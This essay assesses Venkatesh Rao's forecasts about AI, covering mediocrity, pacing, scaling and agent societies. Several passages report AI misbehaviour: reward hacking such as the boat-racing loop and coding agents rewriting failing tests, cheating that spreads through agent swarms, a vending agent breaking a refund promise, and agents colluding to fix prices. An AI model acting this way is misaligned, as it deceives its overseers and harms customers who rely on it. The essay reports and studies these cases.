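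Rao could reply that this is ordinary alignment. In 2022 he had joked that a person who sets a thermostat to 68 degrees has aligned it and solved the problem, and rating chatbot answers is perhaps a bigger version of the same thing. That reply would preserve the claim, but it would narrow "aligned computing" to the control of superhuman systems. There was no working code for that in 2023 because there were no such systems to control.

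### Is cheating mediocrity or misalignment?

Training on approval also rewards a model for looking good even when it isn't. This is one form of reward hacking, which each side has claimed as evidence.

Rao made this point earlier, in his 2018 essay on mediocrity, using a joke from the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach. Bach's "Lebowski theorem", named after the slacker in the Coen brothers' film, holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task that is harder than hacking its own reward function. Rao read this as machine mediocrity, like that of the cook with the chicken stock. On this reading, reward hacking is faintly reassuring, since a machine that can easily reward itself has little reason to conquer anything.

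Safety researchers call the same behaviour misalignment, because the system is pursuing something its designers didn't want. They also doubt that it would only slack off, since an AI that had seized control of its own reward would have a reason to prevent people from taking that control back.

Peter Le Bek, a reader of the 2018 essay, saw this difficulty at the time. He noted that a mediocre human who finds a loophole uses it only a little, while a machine exploits it to the limit. OpenAI had described an example in 2016. It trained a program on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did. Rao defines mediocrity as resistance to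 optimization, so by his definition this program was far from mediocre, because it maximized its score at the expense of finishing the race.

Many of the cheats that now worry developers look more like the cook's. Rao's description fits rather well when a coding agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes, because the agent avoids the work of fixing the code and does nothing further.

If careful engineering can make such cheating rare, Rao could fairly call it an ordinary defect. But the improvement would presumably come from the kind of work he had dismissed as Luddism. Good test results would also be weaker evidence about a model that could detect tests, which is the danger in the second stage of Ngo's scenario.

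### Rao's position in 2026

Rao now writes about AI safety much more often, and his position on policy seems to have changed. On 13 September 2026 he published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, which the technology publisher O'Reilly reissued nine days later. By then, "pacing" had become a common word in Washington and San Francisco. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes it as choosing the speed of AI development and slowing down when further progress would overwhelm institutions. A pause, by contrast, would stop development altogether. Leicht adds that nobody has worked out what pacing would involve in practice.

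Others reached the idea through the fears Rao had mocked. In 2022 he had given a self-improving general intelligence that destroys everyone as his example of a lurid fear. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI and might outrun people's ability to understand and control it. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, quotes this but doesn't believe it, since the companies kept releasing stronger models after endorsing pacing.

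Rao's own reason for pacing is apparently different. In his essay's subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", a play on a military saying, he recommends slowness as a way of getting somewhere sooner. This is consistent with everything he wrote about normal engineering, but harder to reconcile with *Courage in Computing*, where he considered accelerationism one of two philosophies doomed to irrelevance.

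Four days later, Rao published *EA Safety*, subtitled "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems." EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money and talent into AI safety. Rao uses the label for the wider rationalist community, including LessWrong, which he has known for nearly 20 years and where he has many friends. He believes the community sees him as a mostly harmless clown. He used to think it was just as easy to ignore, but he writes that its members have become "too big and consequential to safely ignore", which reflects respect for their influence rather than their conclusions.

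Rao's other posts that autumn point the same way. In late October he compared AI panic to the anxiety that accompanied early capitalism. The post drew 935 likes, about three times as many as *EA Safety* and far more than anything else he published between September and mid-November. Rao seems to think the panic has historical precedents and also to want the technology to go more slowly, and the two views are compatible. He has not publicly taken back the comparison with ghosts.

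## Two forecasts tested: ordinary competence and the limits of scaling

Two of Rao's forecasts are specific enough to test against later developments in AI. In December 2022 he claimed that ordinary competence in open settings is harder for machines than excellence in closed ones. In February 2024 he predicted that training ever larger single models would soon stop working, and that societies of agents were the way forward.

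### Moravec's Wedge

The first forecast grew out of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at draughts or intelligence tests, but hard or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) notes that people find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but didn't match people at identifying the cats until the 2010s.

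By 2018 Rao thought deep learning had made Moravec's paradox obsolete. Tasks like spotting cats had turned out to be computationally heavy rather than hard, and computers could do them once they were powerful enough. He proposed replacing the paradox with Moravec's Wedge, which holds that problems are easy for computers whether people find them hard or easy, and that "What is hard for computers is being mediocre." The name refers to the thin end of a wedge, because in Rao's account a mediocre player holds something back from the present game and so has a way into games that don't exist yet.

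The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts Moravec's paradox, Rao's starting point. In Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he objects that nobody has tested the paradox and that it can't predict which problems will be easy for AI. He thinks it describes what AI researchers find worth working on. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hopeless for both, attract little research, so the remaining tasks may exaggerate the paradox. Rao's version is even harder to test, because "being mediocre" can't be listed as a task. But one can at least ask whether AI reached ordinary performance in open settings before or after outstanding performance in closed ones.

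### Proofs and calculations

Machines are now far beyond ordinary competence on problems with definite answers. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the spacing of the prime numbers. The same month OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. This means that the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, compared with about n^3 for the schoolbook method.

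In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had at first marked several of its answers wrong, but the errors were in the human solutions.

These are triumphs of what Rao calls excellent computing, but he expected such triumphs to come before ordinary competence, and these came after it. By his own reckoning, ChatGPT could write like a middling columnist in December 2022. Bownds relays a *Wall Street Journal* timeline in which AI had trouble with elementary mathematics in 2023, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and gold in 2025, and had a perfect score by 2026. Chess and Go do fit Rao's ordering, since machines mastered them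 long before they could write a passable essay.

Rao (2026), in *The Curiously Playable Universe*, answers that AI has only worked on mathematics in a form people had already prepared. AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 Olympiad, worked in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. It trained on millions of problems, with feedback on whether each proof passed. People had spent more than a century making mathematics that much like a game. In *Commodity Intelligence* (May 2026), Rao calls such fields, including computer code and protein folding, unexpectedly playable. They are regular enough for a machine to get further than expected, though they aren't closed like chess.

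This amendment is sensible, but it removes much of the forecast's content. In 2022 a reader could say in advance that chess was closed and writing was open. If we can tell that a field is playable only once a machine does well in it, the idea can explain successes but not predict them. A more testable version would be that machines improve fastest where their attempts can be checked quickly and reliably. This is possible for proofs and code, but mostly not for running a business.

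### Open-ended work

Rao wrote in 2022 that nobody knows how to run a "best writing" contest. But judges can say which of two pieces they prefer without defining excellence, and enough of these choices produce a ranking. Since 2023, the website Chatbot Arena has used blind votes between pairs of answers to give language models chess-style ratings. The votes reflect popularity as much as quality, as does success in most writing careers.

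OpenAI applied the same method to office work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied about 48% of the time. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 71%. The human experts had 14 years' experience on average, so these results are well past parity with mediocre people. The tasks were tidy, though, with written instructions, any files needed, and no chance of something unexpected happening halfway through.

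A harsher test appeared a month after *GDPval*. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and video games. They asked whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved greatly since, so the figure is a poor guide to what they can do in late 2026. But it dates from three months after AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, and at that point Rao's ordering held. It also held in AI research. Naam (2026) reports in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding scores would suggest.

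*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is the test closest to Rao's idea of survival. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, against $844 for the one person who tried. But every model had runs that failed badly, and in one an agent tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. On a later version that lasts a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, thought a good strategy could make around $63,000. The agent also promised a customer a refund and never sent it. These results closely match Rao's description of mediocre computing, including its cutting of corners where nobody is checking.

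The evidence from writing points the other way. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked writers with graduate training and several AI models to imitate 50 award-winning authors. When the models worked only from prompts, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions in blind comparisons. After the researchers further trained a model on each author's books, the experts preferred the AI versions for both style and quality. The passages were short, so the study doesn't show that a model can sustain a novel. Still, AI outperformed skilled writers at literary prose, which was Rao's own example of work with no measure of excellence.

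### An AI-native newsletter

Rao's own practice is evidence too. On 5 September 2026 he declared his newsletter "fully AI-native", meaning he uses AI at every stage, from finding ideas to writing the text, and no longer labels the results. He leaves most of the AI's verbal habits in place and doesn't mind sounding like what he calls an index fund. He finds that AI weakens his quirks and irony but encourages his taste for grand theories, which is the part he cares about.

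Rao had more trouble with a chatbot built from his old writing. Running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, it gave long answers on subjects he knows nothing about and would not have discussed. To make it sound like him, he had to add filters modelled on his ignorance and indifference. This is the best evidence he offers for the Wedge, because it took extra work to give the chatbot a particular person's limits, even though it could easily draw on more knowledge than he has.

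### Brick and reinforced concrete

Rao makes his second, blunter forecast in *Massed Muddler Intelligence*. He calls monolithic scaling (training ever larger single models on more data and computing power) "doomed" to technical failure at a scale that was fast approaching. He compares it to building a 2,500-foot skyscraper out of brick, which would never stand up, whatever architects thought of its value to the city. In this comparison, agents are the reinforced concrete that should replace the brick. He expected data centres 10 or 100 times larger than those of early 2024 to run into insurmountable problems with moving data and managing memory.

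Rao had a possible conflict of interest. His client Tenstorrent had just released its first developer kits, and he suggested in the essay that engineers buy one, though he said the views were his own.

Rao took the word "muddler" from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who described two ways of making policy in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). In the root method, officials settle their goals, gather all the relevant information, compare every option and choose the best. In the branch method, they compare a few options that differ only slightly from what they already do, try one, see what happens and adjust. Lindblom argued that only the branch method works on complicated problems. Rao calls the root method "godding through" and thinks training a giant model is an example, because the model is meant to absorb everything relevant in advance. "You can't train your way out of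 experimentation needs," he writes. He concedes that muddlers can get stuck on a poor solution when every small change makes things worse, and that they then need a random push.

He admits he has no blueprint and offers four doctrines instead. The first is embodiment, the idea that an AI's physical form affects what it can become. For example, a robot can run from danger, while a program in a shared data centre has to rely on encryption and protected memory.

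The second is boundary intelligence. Rao argues that beyond a certain size, an AI's intelligence depends more on how it manages the data crossing its boundary than on how it processes data inside. As a body grows, its volume increases faster than its surface area, and he suspects that big models likewise have too much interior for the amount of new information they take in from the world.

The third is temporality, the demand that an AI live and learn in real time. The fourth is personhood, by which Rao here means showing others a stable and fairly predictable face, which has nothing to do with consciousness. This stability lets large numbers of people combine into firms and states, much as cells combine into bodies. Rao wants agents to have the same property so that a society of them can grow without anyone designing the whole.

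### What happened to scaling

The technical failure has not happened. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model when Rao wrote, took about 2×10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26, roughly 25 times as many. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers.

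The one year that favored Rao's forecast was 2025. That February, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, and charged developers 30 times as much for input as it did for GPT-4o. The model was only modestly better, and OpenAI withdrew it from developers within five months. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was getting better returns from training models to reason. Increasing size alone therefore gave poor returns for a while, but that is a much weaker claim than Rao's, which was that the tower would fall down. Rao also granted that "monolithic" might be a caricature of engineers' work. His forecast would be impossible to refute if every clever way of dividing up a large model counted as reinforced concrete.

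Rao was right about agents early, when they barely worked in February 2024. By 2026 they were a normal way to use AI. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent directing several others did 90% better than a single agent on the company's internal research test, though such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Many people credit a swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

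But agents haven't replaced large models, because the best agents run on them. Anthropic also found that switching to a newer model helped more than letting an older one use twice as many tokens. Naam argues that extra agents mainly add speed, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks very quickly and may disappear. He notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Teams in which a lead agent assigns subtasks also look more like a company than like the market economy Rao had in mind.

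### Models that stop learning

Rao's complaint about time has held up best. He pointed out that GPT-4 couldn't become GPT-5 by learning from ongoing experience. A model takes in something like a thousand years of experience in a few months of training, then stays the same while the world changes, until its makers train a new one.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar point in June 2025. He imagined teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No student would learn to play, however good the notes, and Patel thought working with language models was much like this.

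Developers have mostly worked around the problem. Agents search the web, keep notes in files and read them back at the start of the next session, so they can pick up a project where they left off. But the notes don't change the underlying model, and in May 2026 Rao still listed models' decline after their training date among the basic facts about AI. He had presented this decline as a reason why scaling would fail, but it has turned out that companies can manage it by releasing new models often.

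### Can agents govern one another?

Rao wanted social contract theory to replace alignment theory. Agents and people would influence one another, and a society would ostracize a bad agent instead of "lobotomizing an unruly model". He compared this arrangement to liberal democracy and thought regulating it would be like regulating an economy.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

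This counts against Rao's hope that mutual influence would restrain agents, because the same influence also spread the misconduct. Ostracism is harsher than rejecting a piece of work and might be more effective, but only if it happened before the neighbours had learned the misconduct. Rao's essay offers a possible defence by distinguishing true agents from sheep, which are clever but mostly copy one another. Vaid's agents behaved like sheep, so on this reading nobody has yet built a muddler agent and Rao's proposal remains untested.

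Competition might work better than fellowship. In *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*, the science-fiction writer David Brin (2026) argues that setting AIs against one another under well-defined incentives is the only conceivable route to a soft landing, because rivalry is how modern societies partly tamed human predators. He cites a report that Anthropic's agents started a turf war when the company gave them the same task. But rivals can also collude. When Andon Labs had several agents run competing vending machines, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed fixing prices, and others went along. Human markets have the same problem and rely on outside courts and regulators to deal with it.

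### Rao's restatements in 2026

Rao still objects to the idea of "general intelligence" but has dropped much of the engineering argument. In *Commodity Intelligence* he compares language models to index funds that hold commodities such as coal and potatoes, because the models contain mostly common knowledge that many people have already digested. He thinks talk of general intelligence confuses two meanings of "general", generally available and universally capable. He argues that even OpenAI's solution of a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946 fits this account, because mathematicians had spent 80 years making the area familiar.

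The matrix multiplication result fits less well. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a system that mostly repeated the consensus would have looked for the wrong answer. Common ideas can evidently be combined to produce a result that nobody knew.

Rao's *Our Eukaryotic Moment* (September 2026) draws an analogy from biology. About two billion years ago, one cell took in another, which became the mitochondrion, the part that supplies energy. At some point in the same long transition, the cell's genes became enclosed in a nucleus. Rao casts humans as the mitochondria of a new kind of culture and AI as its nucleus. He argues against picturing AI as a brain in a box, and he likens words such as "super" and "general" to the epicycles astronomers once used to keep the Earth at the centre of the universe.

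The comparison fits poorly with the earlier essay, in which people and agents were to govern one another as rough equals, because mitochondria have lost most of their genes to the nucleus and can't live outside the cell. Rao regards the prospect as neither obviously good nor obviously bad.
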